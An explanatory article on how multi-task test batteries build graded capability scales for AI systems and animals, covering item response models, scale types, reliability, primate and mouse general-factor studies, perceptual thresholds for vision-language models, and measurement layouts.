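# Graded capability scales for AI systems: how multi-task test batteries build and validate them

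## What is a graded capability scale?

A graded capability scale measures how much of an ability a person, animal or AI system has, in levels or units rather than as pass or fail. Researchers build one by giving a subject many different tasks and inferring the level of ability that best explains its successes and failures. Psychologists have long used this method on people and, with adjustments, on animals. AI researchers have adopted it mainly to evaluate large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, though some apply it to software that moves around simulated rooms.

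Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, explain the idea with a high jumper. Knowing only that an athlete succeeded in 85% of past jumps is little help in predicting the next one, because the success rate depends on how high the bar was each time. But if the athlete reliably clears two metres and reliably fails above that, we can predict failure at three metres even if the athlete has never attempted that height.

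Most published results for AI systems are percentage scores like 85%. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that scored 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Even someone who knows that a particular problem in the set is very easy or very hard can't use this score to estimate the model's chance of solving it. The score also predicts performance on other mathematics tests poorly.

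### Performance, capability and demand

An *item* is one question or trial that a subject passes or fails, such as a jump or a competition problem. A *test battery* is a set of different tasks that researchers give to the same subjects to compare results across tasks. *Performance* is what a subject did on the items it was given. *Capability* is what the subject can do (some papers, including that of Zhou and colleagues, call it ability). Researchers observe only performance and have to infer capability from it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts capabilities such as mathematical skill with height, which can be measured directly.

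The *demand level* of an item is how much of a given capability the item requires. In the high jump, it is the height of the bar. Most interesting items make several demands at once, which makes it harder to infer any one capability from the results. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated agent that has to reach a reward hidden behind one of three walls. To succeed, the agent must understand that the reward still exists when out of sight (object permanence), remember which wall hides it, and find its way there. If it fails, the cause could be a weakness in any of these three abilities. But if it does well on other items that demand a lot of memory and navigation and involve no hiding, the cause is probably weak object permanence.

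A *capability profile* lists a subject's levels on several capabilities side by side. Zhou and colleagues give a toy example with four capabilities, in which a system has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item has demand levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system's levels add up to nine and the item's to only five, but the system is predicted to fail because the item needs level 4 on the second capability and the system has level 2. A single summary number, such as the general factor that psychologists extract from test batteries, would not show which capability falls short.

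### Why an average score depends on the items

The items in any test are a sample of the many its makers could have used. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks (published sets of items for comparing systems) and found that 12.3% took their items solely from datasets that were at hand. Such a sample can mislead. Contestants in AIME, a mathematics contest, work without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score would therefore not predict its results on similar problems with larger numbers, where, as Bean and colleagues note, language models struggle.

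To separate the subject from the choice of items, researchers use an *item response model*, a formula that gives the chance of success from the subject's capability and the item's demand level. The simplest, known as the Rasch model after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(capability − demand)))

where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Only the gap between capability and demand matters. When the two are equal, the chance is exactly 50%, and that equality is what gives a capability level its meaning: it is the demand level at which the subject succeeds half the time. Each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of success by e.

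Take a system with capability 3. On an item of demand level 2 the gap is 1, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. At demand level 3 it is 50%. At demand level 4 the gap is −1 and the chance drops to 27%. Now give this system two batteries of 100 items each, one mostly easy and one mostly hard:

| Demand level | Chance of success | Items in easy battery | Expected passes | Items in hard battery | Expected passes |
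|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 60 | 44 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 50% | 30 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| 4 | 27% | 10 | 3 | 60 | 16 |
| All | | 100 | 62 | 100 | 38 |

The same system averages 62% on the easy battery and 38% on the hard one because the items differ in difficulty. A researcher who knows their demand levels can use the formula in reverse to estimate the system's capability from either score. Both 62 passes on the easy battery and 38 on the hard one give a capability of 3, to within a few hundredths. Because chance affects the number of passes, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.2 with 100 items like these, so a difference of 0.1 between two systems would mean very little.

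Zhou and colleagues make the same point with real results. On about 3,800 items that mainly test knowledge of the natural sciences, Meta's model Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct averaged 62%. The curve they fitted to its success rate at each demand level crossed 50% at 4.3, which is its capability score. If they repeated the 699 hardest items 500 times, the average would fall below 40% but the capability score would stay at 4.3. The score stays the same partly by construction, because repeating an item does not change the success rate at its level, and the curve depends on those rates. A harder test would use new items, and the score would then hold steady only if their demand levels were assigned correctly.

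The one-line formula also has no term for how sharply success gives way to failure. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses a common extension that adds one by multiplying the gap by a second number, the item's discrimination. With a discrimination of 3, the system above would pass 95% of items at demand level 2 and 5% at demand level 4. As discrimination increases, the curve approaches a step, which describes the idealised high jumper who always clears two metres and never clears more. The formula also doesn't account for guessing. It lets the chance of success sink towards zero on very hard items, whereas a subject that picks at random among four options will be right a quarter of the time.

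Human testing usually estimates demand levels from the answers of a large group of test takers, while also estimating the test takers' capabilities. Burden and colleagues object that the group of AI systems keeps changing, so adding new systems can alter the estimates for old ones. The alternative is to set demand levels in advance from the content of each item.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

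How a capability score can be used depends on the type of scale it is on. The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the usual classification of scales in 1946, and three of its types matter here.

On an *ordinal* scale, only the order of the levels has meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* explains that the Mohs scale of mineral hardness is based on observing which materials can scratch which. A mineral at 8 is harder than one at 4, but the scale gives no grounds for calling it twice as hard, or for thinking that the step from 8 to 9 equals the step from 4 to 5. Averages on such a scale can be misleading because they depend on the numbers chosen as labels. Suppose system A is at level 3 on two capabilities, and system B is at level 1 on one and level 4 on the other. A has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But relabeling the top level from 4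 to 10 preserves the order and gives B the higher average, 5.5 against 3.

An *interval* scale has equal steps, so differences and averages are meaningful. In Celsius, for example, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise as going from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 because the zero is arbitrary. A *ratio* scale, such as length in metres or temperature in Kelvin, also has a true zero, which is needed to say that one value is twice another.

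The item response formula by itself yields an interval scale at best. Adding 100 to the system's capability and to every demand level leaves every predicted chance of success unchanged, so test results can't show where zero is. Zhou and colleagues want a ratio scale, on which an item at level 6 is twice as demanding as one at level 3, so they set the zero themselves by defining level 0 as no demand. Their annotators assign only whole numbers from 0 to 5, which looks ordinal. The defence is that researchers commonly treat ordinal scales with five or more levels as interval or ratio scales.

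That defence gives little support to claims about ratios. Prunty and colleagues also grade items from 0 to 5, but their model multiplies difficulty by e at each level, which makes a level-4 item about seven times as difficult as a level-2 item. On the scale of Zhou and colleagues, it would be twice as demanding. The researchers chose these conventions, and a record of passes and failures can't show which is correct, so "twice as capable" is best read as reflecting a modelling choice. Claims about order are better supported, as are claims about differences where the formula fits the data.

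### Reliability and construct validity

*Reliability* is the extent to which a measure gives the same result when repeated. *Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures the capability its makers say it measures. A useful scale needs both. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that reliability does not guarantee construct validity, since a benchmark can return the same score every time and still fail to capture much of the capability it is meant to measure.

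In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On questions held back for testing, the model beat every leading image-reading model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The study did not measure reliability, but the model should get practically the same score on every run if its randomness is switched off. That score is still worthless as a measure of reading X-rays, because it reflects skill at exploiting patterns in the wording of the questions.

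Other datasets have the same problem. Asadi and colleagues also ran four leading models of late 2025 on six widely used image and video benchmarks without supplying any images, and the models kept 70–80% of their normal scores on average. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a test about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a test of expert knowledge with pictures. Benchmark makers often do not check for this. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

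### Two assumptions behind the method

Taking batteries from animals and people to software means taking over two assumptions that the formula does not display.

One assumption is that tasks have the same underlying structure for every subject, so that an item which tests memory in a child or a crow also tests memory in a program. Test batteries for humans are built for adults, who can be expected to share basic capacities for perceiving, reasoning and communicating. AI systems don't share our evolutionary history or development, and Prunty and colleagues conclude that test designers cannot safely assume a common foundation. For example, the X-ray questions require vision from a radiologist, but they required the text-only model only to be familiar with how such questions are phrased, so a demand level for vision would be meaningless for the model.

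The other assumption is that a subject that can succeed will try to. An animal that is not hungry may ignore a puzzle it could easily solve. The word "try" is awkward for software, but an AI system can also have a capability without showing it, so *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns against reading a failure as proof that the capability is missing. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues attribute part of this gap to what they call propensities, a system's tendencies to behave in particular ways. For instance, a system with excellent communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks, and a scale that ignored this tendency would underestimate those skills.

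The error can be large. Suppose the system with capability 3 skips, and therefore fails, a random half of all items. Its expected score on the easy battery falls from 62% to 31%, and the formula, which has no term for whether the system attempts an item, gives a capability of about 1.6. On the hard battery, the estimate is about 1.9. The mismatch suggests that something besides capability is affecting the scores, but a researcher who ran only one battery would never see it.

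## What have test batteries shown about animals?

Comparative psychologists, who study minds by comparing species, long tested animals with one task at a time. For example, they would hide food in one of two cups, give the animal a clue, and treat a correct choice as a sign of a particular ability. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, questions whether one task is enough to measure an ability. The birds' scores on similar colour tasks were mostly only weakly correlated. If two similar tasks rank the birds differently, a researcher who uses only one learns little about the ability behind both.

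Single tasks also make species hard to compare. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) points out that reviews of primate research combine studies with different methods, and that many studies compared highly trained apes with untrained monkeys. Giving every species the same battery removes much of this problem. It also lets researchers check whether individuals who do well on one task do well on the others.

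### The Primate Cognition Test Battery

Herrmann and colleagues introduced the Primate Cognition Test Battery in 2007. Its 16 tasks fall into six scales, three about the physical world and three about the social world.

| Scale | Number of tasks | What the subject has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Space | 4 | Remember which cups hide food; follow food as it moves between cups; follow a baited cup when the tray rotates or when cups swap places |
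| Quantities | 2 | Choose the larger of two amounts of food; do the same after the experimenter adds more to one side |
| Causality | 4 | Find food by its rattle in a shaken cup; find it by the bump it makes under a cloth; reach it with a stick; choose a working tool over a useless one |
| Social learning | 1 | Open a tube in the way a person has just shown |
| Communication | 3 | Follow a person's pointing or gaze to food; point out food to a person; attract the attention of a person who is looking elsewhere |
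| Theory of mind (grasping what others see and want) | 2 | Look where a person looks; work out which cup a person is trying and failing to open |

Herrmann and colleagues gave the battery to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reports that the children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, and better than the orangutans, but that the children beat both ape species on the social tasks. If humans simply had more of one all-purpose intelligence, the children should have led on both kinds of task.

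Schmitt and colleagues later gave the same tasks to 13 long-tailed macaques and 5 olive baboons, and the monkeys did about as well as the great apes. Chimpanzees beat the macaques only in spatial understanding and tool use. This is surprising if bigger brains bring better scores on every kind of task, though 18 monkeys is a small sample. Schmitt and colleagues also warn that the battery was built to identify specifically human skills, so it may underestimate other primates' abilities and miss differences between them.

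Schmitt and colleagues also controlled for shortcuts. In the task where food moves between cups, an animal could succeed by choosing whichever cup the experimenter touched last, so they added a control condition in which she also touched the cups that the food was never moved to.

The battery is still in use. *Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees (pan troglodytes)* describes how 99 chimpanzees were scored on 13 of its tasks. Researchers convert each task score into its distance from the sample average, then average those distances. An ape's result therefore depends on which other apes took the test. It ranks the ape within the group but doesn't give a level of ability, as the height of the bar does for a high jumper.

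### The positive manifold and the general factor

When people take several different mental tests, those who do well on one tend to do well on the rest. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every correlation between tasks is positive, the *positive manifold*. In an invented battery of four tasks, the correlations might look like this:

| | Memory | Route learning | Counting | Telling odours apart |
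|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Route learning | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Counting | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Telling odours apart | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 1 |

A single hidden quantity could produce this whole table. Suppose it correlates 0.7 with memory, 0.6 with route learning, 0.5 with counting and 0.4 with telling odours apart. If the tasks have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their correlations with the hidden quantity, so memory and route learning correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The hidden quantity is called the *general factor*, or *g*, and each task's correlation with it is the task's *loading*. Squaring a loading gives the share of a task's variance that the factor explains, which is 49% for memory, 16% for odours and an average of 32% across the four tasks.

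Many animal studies use a related technique, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of task scores that varies most between subjects. In the table above, the first component explains 48% of the variance, because it also includes some variance specific to individual tasks. Percentages from the two techniques are not comparable, so they shouldn't be read as equivalent when papers quote them side by side, as they often do. Burkart and colleagues put the usual figure for humans at around 40%.

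### Evidence for a general factor in animals

Mice provide the best evidence for a general factor. Many of the studies share a battery of five learning tasks: learning to fear a signal, acting to avoid something unpleasant, finding the way through a maze, telling odours apart and navigating a water maze. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, report that in several of these studies all the tasks correlated positively and the first factor explained 38–43% of the variance. In the largest sample that Burkart and colleagues list, which had 241 mice, it explained 38%. However, a study of 60 mice that used a different set of tasks found no general factor, and its first component explained only 19% of the variance.

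*General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) reports results from 22 cotton-top tamarin monkeys on 11 tasks. Every task loaded positively on a general factor, but the loadings ranged only from 0.25 to 0.54, and the factor explained about 13% of the variance in the average task. The highest loading came from a task in which the monkey sees food go behind one barrier five times and must then look behind another. Some of the lowest came from tasks that are doubtful measures of thinking, such as grabbing a swinging raisin.

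Banerjee and colleagues used each monkey's estimated general ability to predict which of two monkeys would do better on a task. The predictions were right in 64.5% of comparisons that did not end in a tie. Only about 2% of simulated data sets with no general factor gave a higher rate, so the factor is probably real but weak.

The pigeon evidence is weaker than the title of Flaim and Blaisdell's paper suggests. They gave 22 birds four touchscreen tasks: learning which pictures go together, remembering a colour over a short delay, adjusting when the rewarded colour changes, and pecking quickly at a target. Not every bird completed every task. The correlations between tasks were not all positive. Late in training, picture learning correlated 0.46 with speed but −0.06 with one of the two memory measures. No correlation between tasks remained significant after they corrected for the number of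 comparisons. Their analysis produced two components, which explained 36% and 32% of the variance.

Flaim and Blaisdell left out the speed task because they could not separate the time a pigeon takes to decide from the time it takes to move. Without it, all the remaining measures loaded positively on the first component, but the loading for picture learning was only 0.16 late in training.

Small samples can easily produce figures like these by chance. With about 20 animals and five or six unrelated tasks, the first component explains roughly a third of the variance on average through accidental correlations alone. The pigeons' 36% is barely above that, and so is the 34% that Burkart and colleagues list for 16 New Zealand robins on six tasks. With 241 mice and five tasks, accidental correlations would produce only about a quarter, so chance is a much less plausible explanation for that study's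 38%.

### Null and mixed results

Results for great apes conflict even when the battery is nearly the same. When Herrmann and colleagues reanalysed 15 of their tasks in 2010, they found two factors in the chimpanzees and three in the children, but no general factor in either group. Hopkins and colleagues then gave 13 of the 16 tasks to 99 other chimpanzees and found a general factor. The result held when 86 of the animals repeated the tasks two years later. Some of the difference may come from the choice of tasks and statistical technique, because an analysis that looks for separate groups of tasks can split variance that another would assign to a general factor.

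Studies that pool several species have mostly found no general factor. Amici and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind*, combined data on 99 animals from seven primate species across 17 tasks and found none. A study of 23 great apes on eight tasks didn't find one either, though a few individuals did well across the tasks. Bird studies have generally found a general factor, and Flaim and Blaisdell name song sparrows as the exception. The sparrows' scores gave two factors, and some tasks did not load on the first. Their performance was also inconsistent from year to year, which may explain the result.

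Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*, argue that the usual techniques for reducing many tasks to one or two dimensions can give spurious results when researchers apply them incorrectly. They therefore analyzed the correlations directly. Across 555 pairs of measures, the average correlation was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). A correlation of that size means that one task predicts about 3% of the variance in another. They conclude that support for general intelligence in animals is relatively weak.

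This looks like a contradiction of the mouse results, but most of it comes from the choice of statistic. If all the tasks in a battery correlate equally, the first principal component explains a share of

(1 + (number of tasks − 1) × correlation) / number of tasks

With five tasks and an average correlation of 0.185, the general factor explains 35% of the variance. With no correlation, it still explains 20%. The mouse studies' 38% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.23, which is inside Poirier and colleagues' confidence interval. The same data can be described as "the general factor explains 38% of the variance" or "the tasks correlate weakly", and I think the second is less likely to mislead.

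### What the correlations could mean

Even strong evidence of a positive manifold doesn't show what causes it. One possible cause is associative learning, the ability to learn which events go together. Most animal tasks reward correct choices with food, so an animal that quickly learns which cues lead to food could do well on all of them, even if the tasks look different to the experimenter. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* cites a proposal that associative learning matters more for animals' battery scores, while people are more likely to work out rules.

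Flaim and Blaisdell note that learning to tell a rewarded cue from an unrewarded one is related to the general factor in mice and birds, but an early study of children found no relation between a similarly simple task and IQ. In people, the relation appears with harder association tasks. They suggest that simple tasks may be demanding for animals because everything about the experiment is new to them. If so, the same task could require different abilities depending on the subject's experience.

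Burkart and colleagues defend the general factor by citing what else it predicts. In mice, it correlates with working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and selective attention. In a study of 26 mice, it also predicted success on reasoning tasks, including one that required the animals to infer what a new item meant by ruling out the familiar ones. Training working memory raised mice's scores on the factor. Fear, anxiety and physical ability did not explain the factor. Skill at linking cues with food would not obviously produce this pattern on its own, although exploratory behaviour was also related to the factor in several of the studies.

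Burkart and colleagues attribute many of the null results to small samples and noisy scores. They add that studies that pool species seem to have large samples but include only a few animals from each species, and that species differ in habits that help on some tasks and not on others. For instance, chimpanzees and orangutans extract hidden food more than bonobos and gorillas do, which could weaken correlations across the whole group. This explanation is plausible, but small samples are just as much a problem for the positive findings. Burkart and colleagues also accept that a statistical factor needs independent evidence before anyone calls it general intelligence, and that researchers have gathered little such evidence for primates.

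In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reject inferring an underlying trait from a general factor. They argue that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, and that patterns of variation between individuals don't justify conclusions about how a mind is organised. Burkart and colleagues discuss one model in which independent mental processes help one another develop. By adulthood all the abilities correlate, so factor analysis finds a general factor even though no single underlying ability ever existed.

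*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that the general factor is a feature of the population sampled and doesn't measure how general any one individual's abilities are. If every animal in a group were equally good at everything, there would be no differences to correlate and so no general factor. This also limits its use for building a capability scale.

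### How repeatable are the scores?

These correlations also depend on how reliable the scores are. *The repeatability of cognitive performance* (Cauchoix et al., 2018) combined 44 studies of 25 species to measure repeatability, the proportion of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between individuals. Repeatability is 1 if every animal keeps its exact position relative to the others, and 0 if all differences between scores are noise or temporary changes. The averages were between 0.15 and 0.28, both when animals repeated a task and when they took different tasks meant to measure the same ability.

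Those low numbers affect how we should read Poirier and colleagues' average correlation of 0.185, because random error weakens correlations. In the standard formula, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tasks' reliabilities. If both tasks had a reliability of 0.25, a true correlation of 0.74 would appear as 0.185. The true correlations may be lower than that, because the two reviews cover different tasks and animals may really change between sessions. But weak correlations between such unreliable tasks can't rule out a strong common factor.

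### Separating traits, states and error

Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023), in *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, set out to find how much of an ape's score is lasting. Their subjects were 43 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans at Leipzig Zoo. About every two weeks, for a year and a half, the apes took the same short battery, making 28 rounds in all. The five tasks were:

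- following a person's gaze to the ceiling
- choosing a cup that rattles when shaken
- choosing the other cup when the shaken one is silent
- choosing seven pieces of food over five
- waiting 20 seconds for two food pellets when one is available immediately

The waiting task ran only in the second half of the study. It replaced a rule-switching task that had given neither stable nor reliable results.

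The model treats each score as the sum of three parts:

score = trait + state + error

The *trait* is the part of an ape's score that stays the same across all the rounds. The *state* is how far the ape is from its own usual level on a particular day, perhaps because it is distracted or unusually keen. *Error* is the rest, such as the effect of lucky guesses. One total score per day could not separate state from error, so Bohn and colleagues split each day's trials on a task into two halves and scored them separately.

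Comparing the halves makes the separation possible. Two halves from the same day share both the ape's trait and its state that day, so only error makes them differ. Two halves from different days share only the trait. Suppose that scores from the same day correlate at 0.75 across apes and scores from different days at 0.60. Then:

1. Trait and state together make up 75% of the variance, and error makes up the other 25%. The 75% is the reliable variance.
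2. The trait alone makes up 60%.
3. The state makes up the difference, 15%.
4. The trait's share of the reliable variance is 0.60 / 0.75, or 80%.

The actual model fits all the rounds together and allows for the small number of possible scores, but it relies on the same comparisons. For all five tasks, traits accounted for more than 75% of the reliable variance. Reliability was around 0.75 for most tasks, so traits accounted for a little over half of the total variance in half a day's scores, about twice the highest average in the meta-analysis. Using one experimenter and a fixed procedure may have raised this share. The short gaps between rounds may have raised it too, since scores from nearby rounds correlated more strongly.

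The food-quantity task shows why the separation is useful. As a group, the apes chose the larger amount more often than chance throughout the study, but the task's reliability was only 0.47. Correlations between rounds were also low, which on its own might have suggested that the apes' abilities fluctuated. In the model, however, almost all of the reliable variance came from stable differences between apes, which the task measured poorly. A task can therefore show what a group can do without reliably ranking its members.

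When the shaken cup was silent, the apes as a group chose at chance level for most of the first half of the study and improved in the second, but the task still measured differences between individuals reasonably well. A few individuals, mostly from one chimpanzee group, improved quite suddenly and then kept their new level. Bohn and colleagues saw no steady improvement shared by all the apes, even after hundreds of rewarded trials, though they don't claim to have ruled out associative learning as an explanation.

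Bohn and colleagues also estimated correlations between the traits themselves, which removes the weakening effect of measurement error. In the first half of the study, the only substantial correlation was between choosing the larger amount and choosing the cup that was not shaken. This correlation appeared again in the second half, along with four others, some involving the new waiting task. Gaze following mostly had little correlation with the other tasks. Because there were so few apes, they could compare only two tasks at a time, and they consider it premature to infer that the tasks share mental processes.

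The same caution applies to the word "trait", which in this model covers any lasting influence on an ape's scores. An ape that is always more eager for food or more attentive than others would score consistently higher, and the model would count that advantage as part of its trait.

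## How is perceptual ability graded and told apart from other abilities?

Perception is easier than most abilities to separate from influences like eagerness, because an experimenter can make an item harder to see without changing anything else about it. On an optician's letter chart, for example, the letters shrink from row to row while the task of naming them stays the same, and the row where a patient starts to fail gives a level in physical units.

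### The threshold method

To find a threshold, the experimenter varies one physical quantity, such as an object's size, distance or blur, the clutter around it, or how much of it is hidden. Plotting the subject's success rate against this quantity usually gives an S-shaped curve, called a psychometric function. The threshold is the level of the quantity at which success falls to a set rate.

*Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (2026) describes two ways to collect the data. In the method of constant stimuli, the experimenter fixes the stimulus levels in advance and runs many trials at each. In a staircase, the item gets easier after a mistake and harder after one or more correct answers. Most trials fall near the threshold, so a staircase needs fewer trials.

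The set rate has to allow for guessing. Someone who picks blindly between two answers is right half the time, so *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026), a study of how well people and a trained model tell two correlations apart, uses 75%, halfway between chance and perfection. With four answers, the same reasoning gives 62.5%. A fuller formula, in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026), is

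success rate = guess rate + (1 − guess rate − lapse rate) × S

where S is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the item gets easier. The lapse rate covers slips on items that the subject can see perfectly well. Without it, a careless subject would look short-sighted.

Measured perceptual ability still depends partly on effort. In the experiment that *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* analyses, larger incentives reduced lapses and made the curve about twice as steep. They hardly moved its midpoint, where subjects were equally likely to give either of two answers. But a threshold set at 75% correct would have improved, because a steeper curve reaches that level after a smaller change in the stimulus. With AI systems, the wording of the prompt can matter too. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) estimated how much contrast open models need to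 detect a pattern, and the estimates depended partly on the phrasing.

Thresholds are attractive mainly because they have units. *The Perceptual Cost of Passthrough* (2026), a study of vision through headsets, explains that acuity is the smallest gap the eye can resolve, measured as an angle. A person with 20/40 vision sees from 20 feet what someone with normal vision sees from 40. Angles have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one person can resolve a gap half the size of another's. Few other capabilities have similar units. Memory can be measured in seconds or number of objects, but reasoning and social understanding have no obvious physical quantity to vary.

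### An eye exam for AI models

Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, gave a version of the letter chart to seven vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Each image showed a random five-character code on a plain grey canvas. A thick red ring marked the code so that the model didn't have to search for it. The test used ten character heights, from 4 to 128 pixels, and four canvas sizes, with 20 codes for each combination. A blind guess would get the whole code right about once in five million tries, so a threshold at 50% correct needs no correction for guessing.

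| Model, at its default or equivalent setting | Threshold on a canvas 1,024 pixels wide | 4,096 pixels wide | 8,000 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 pixels | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.2 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3 | 4 to 6 | image rejected |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

The first column can't rank the best models because the smallest letters were 4 pixels tall, and a threshold of 4.2 is almost at that limit. The rise across the columns comes largely from the online services, which shrink big images before the model receives them. Vohra and Xu checked this by running the Claude models at an older, lower limit, which leaves 1.74 times fewer pixels along each side of the largest canvas. If shrinking alone explained the rise, the thresholds should have risen by the same factor. They rose by a factor of 1.73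 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet, though only by about 1.55 on the next canvas down. These figures therefore grade a model together with its service. Shrinking doesn't fully explain Qwen's results, because its host leaves the three smaller canvases at full size and its threshold still rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels.

Thresholds for printed text also worked poorly for photographs. Vohra and Xu used them in a rule for deciding when to enlarge an image, which assumed that the important detail was 16 pixels tall. For the Claude and Gemini models, the rule left at least 96% of photos unenlarged and scored 11 to 14 points below cutting every photo into tiles. In one of the photo sets, the median target was 36 pixels across, far above any text threshold in the table, yet tiles still raised accuracy by 8 to 18 points. Reading a letter and answering a question about an object need separate thresholds.

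### Separating seeing from getting there

Unlike an eye exam, which requires little besides sight, most tests of animals and simulated agents also require other abilities. In the Animal-AI Environment (Voudouris, Slater et al., 2023), an agent moves around a walled arena to collect rewards before time runs out. Researchers have rebuilt thousands of animal experiments in it and have used it to compare software with people and with language models. In one task, the agent is frozen in place while a green ball drops behind a blue wall, and then has to fetch the ball. If the agent never reaches the ball, its sight, memory or navigation could be at fault.

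A battery can separate these explanations by varying the demands independently. Suppose one agent has weak sight. It spots 90% of large rewards but only 30% of small ones, and it reaches 90% of those it spots, near or far. A second agent has weak navigation. It spots 90% of rewards, large or small, and reaches 90% of the near ones it spots but only 30% of the far ones. An agent must both spot and reach a reward to succeed, so its chance of success on an item is the product of the two rates.

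| Reward | Weak sight | Weak navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Large and near | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% |
| Large and far | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% |
| Small and near | 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% |
| Small and far | 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% | 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% |
| Average | 54% | 54% |

Both agents average 54%, and their results differ only in the two middle rows. If every small reward in the battery were far away and every large one near, the agents would have the same expected results no matter how many items they took.

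Multiplication is the right rule here because neither capability can replace the other. Multiplying 0.9 for seeing by 0.3 for navigating gives 0.27, which is lower than either. Averaging them would give 0.6, as if seeing well could make up for navigating poorly. Addition suits cases where one capability can make up for another, such as two independent ways of finding the same reward.

### How a measurement layout works

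A *measurement layout* turns this reasoning into a statistical model of a single subject. Burden and colleagues, who introduced the method, build one from five ingredients:

1. *Item features* are the known properties of each item that could affect success, such as the distance to the reward.
2. *Capabilities* are the unknown levels that the researchers want. Each takes its range and its units from the demand it has to meet, so if distance is in metres, navigation is too.
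3. *Biases* are preferences that help on some items and hurt on others, such as a tendency to turn right.
4. *Noise* covers whatever the rest of the model can't explain.
5. *Linking functions* are the formulas that combine all these into a chance of success.

Biases should have their own term because they can look like poor perception. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, showed four chat products eye charts of the letter E turned in different directions. In its fast mode, Claude read every letter correctly when they all pointed down and none when they all pointed up, mostly because it mistook up for down. It could evidently make out the letters, since it was right about 99% of the time on charts with mixed directions, but its overall accuracy of 76% would suggest mediocre perception.

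For simple tasks in the Animal-AI Environment, Burden and colleagues use these formulas, in which S is the same curve as in the Rasch model:

navigating = S(navigation capability − distance × (1 + ½ × behind) + side bias × side)

seeing = S(visual capability − smallness of the reward)

chance of success = (1 − noise) × navigating × seeing + noise × a constant

"Behind" is 1 if the reward starts behind the agent, ½ if it is to one side and 0 if it is in front. "Side" is −1 for left, 1 for right and 0 for the middle. Suppose an agent has a navigation capability of 3 and a rightward bias of 0.5, and the reward is 2 units to its left. The distance counts as 2.5 and the bias subtracts another 0.5, so the gap is 0 and the agent has a 50% chance of reaching the reward. If the reward is 2 units to its right, the gap is 1 and the chance is 73%.

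Researchers know the features and the results but not the capabilities, so they first use the model to infer the capabilities from the other two. Suppose one of the invented agents is equally likely to have weak sight or weak navigation. If it fails to get a small, far reward, we can't tell which weakness it has, because both kinds of agent fail there equally often. If it then gets a small, near reward, weak navigation becomes three times as likely as weak sight, because agents with weak navigation succeed there 81% of the time and agents with weak sight only 27%. If it also fails to get a large, far reward, the odds go up by another factor of 3.8 (agents with weak navigation fail there 73% of the time, and agents with weak sight 19%). The odds are now about 11.5 to 1, so we can be 92% sure that navigation is the problem.

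The model can then predict results on new items. For another small, near reward, it weights the two profiles' chances of success, 81% and 27%, by the profiles' probabilities, 92% and 8%, which gives about 77%. The real software does this with thousands of sampled combinations of capability levels, bias and noise instead of two profiles. It needs no results from other agents.

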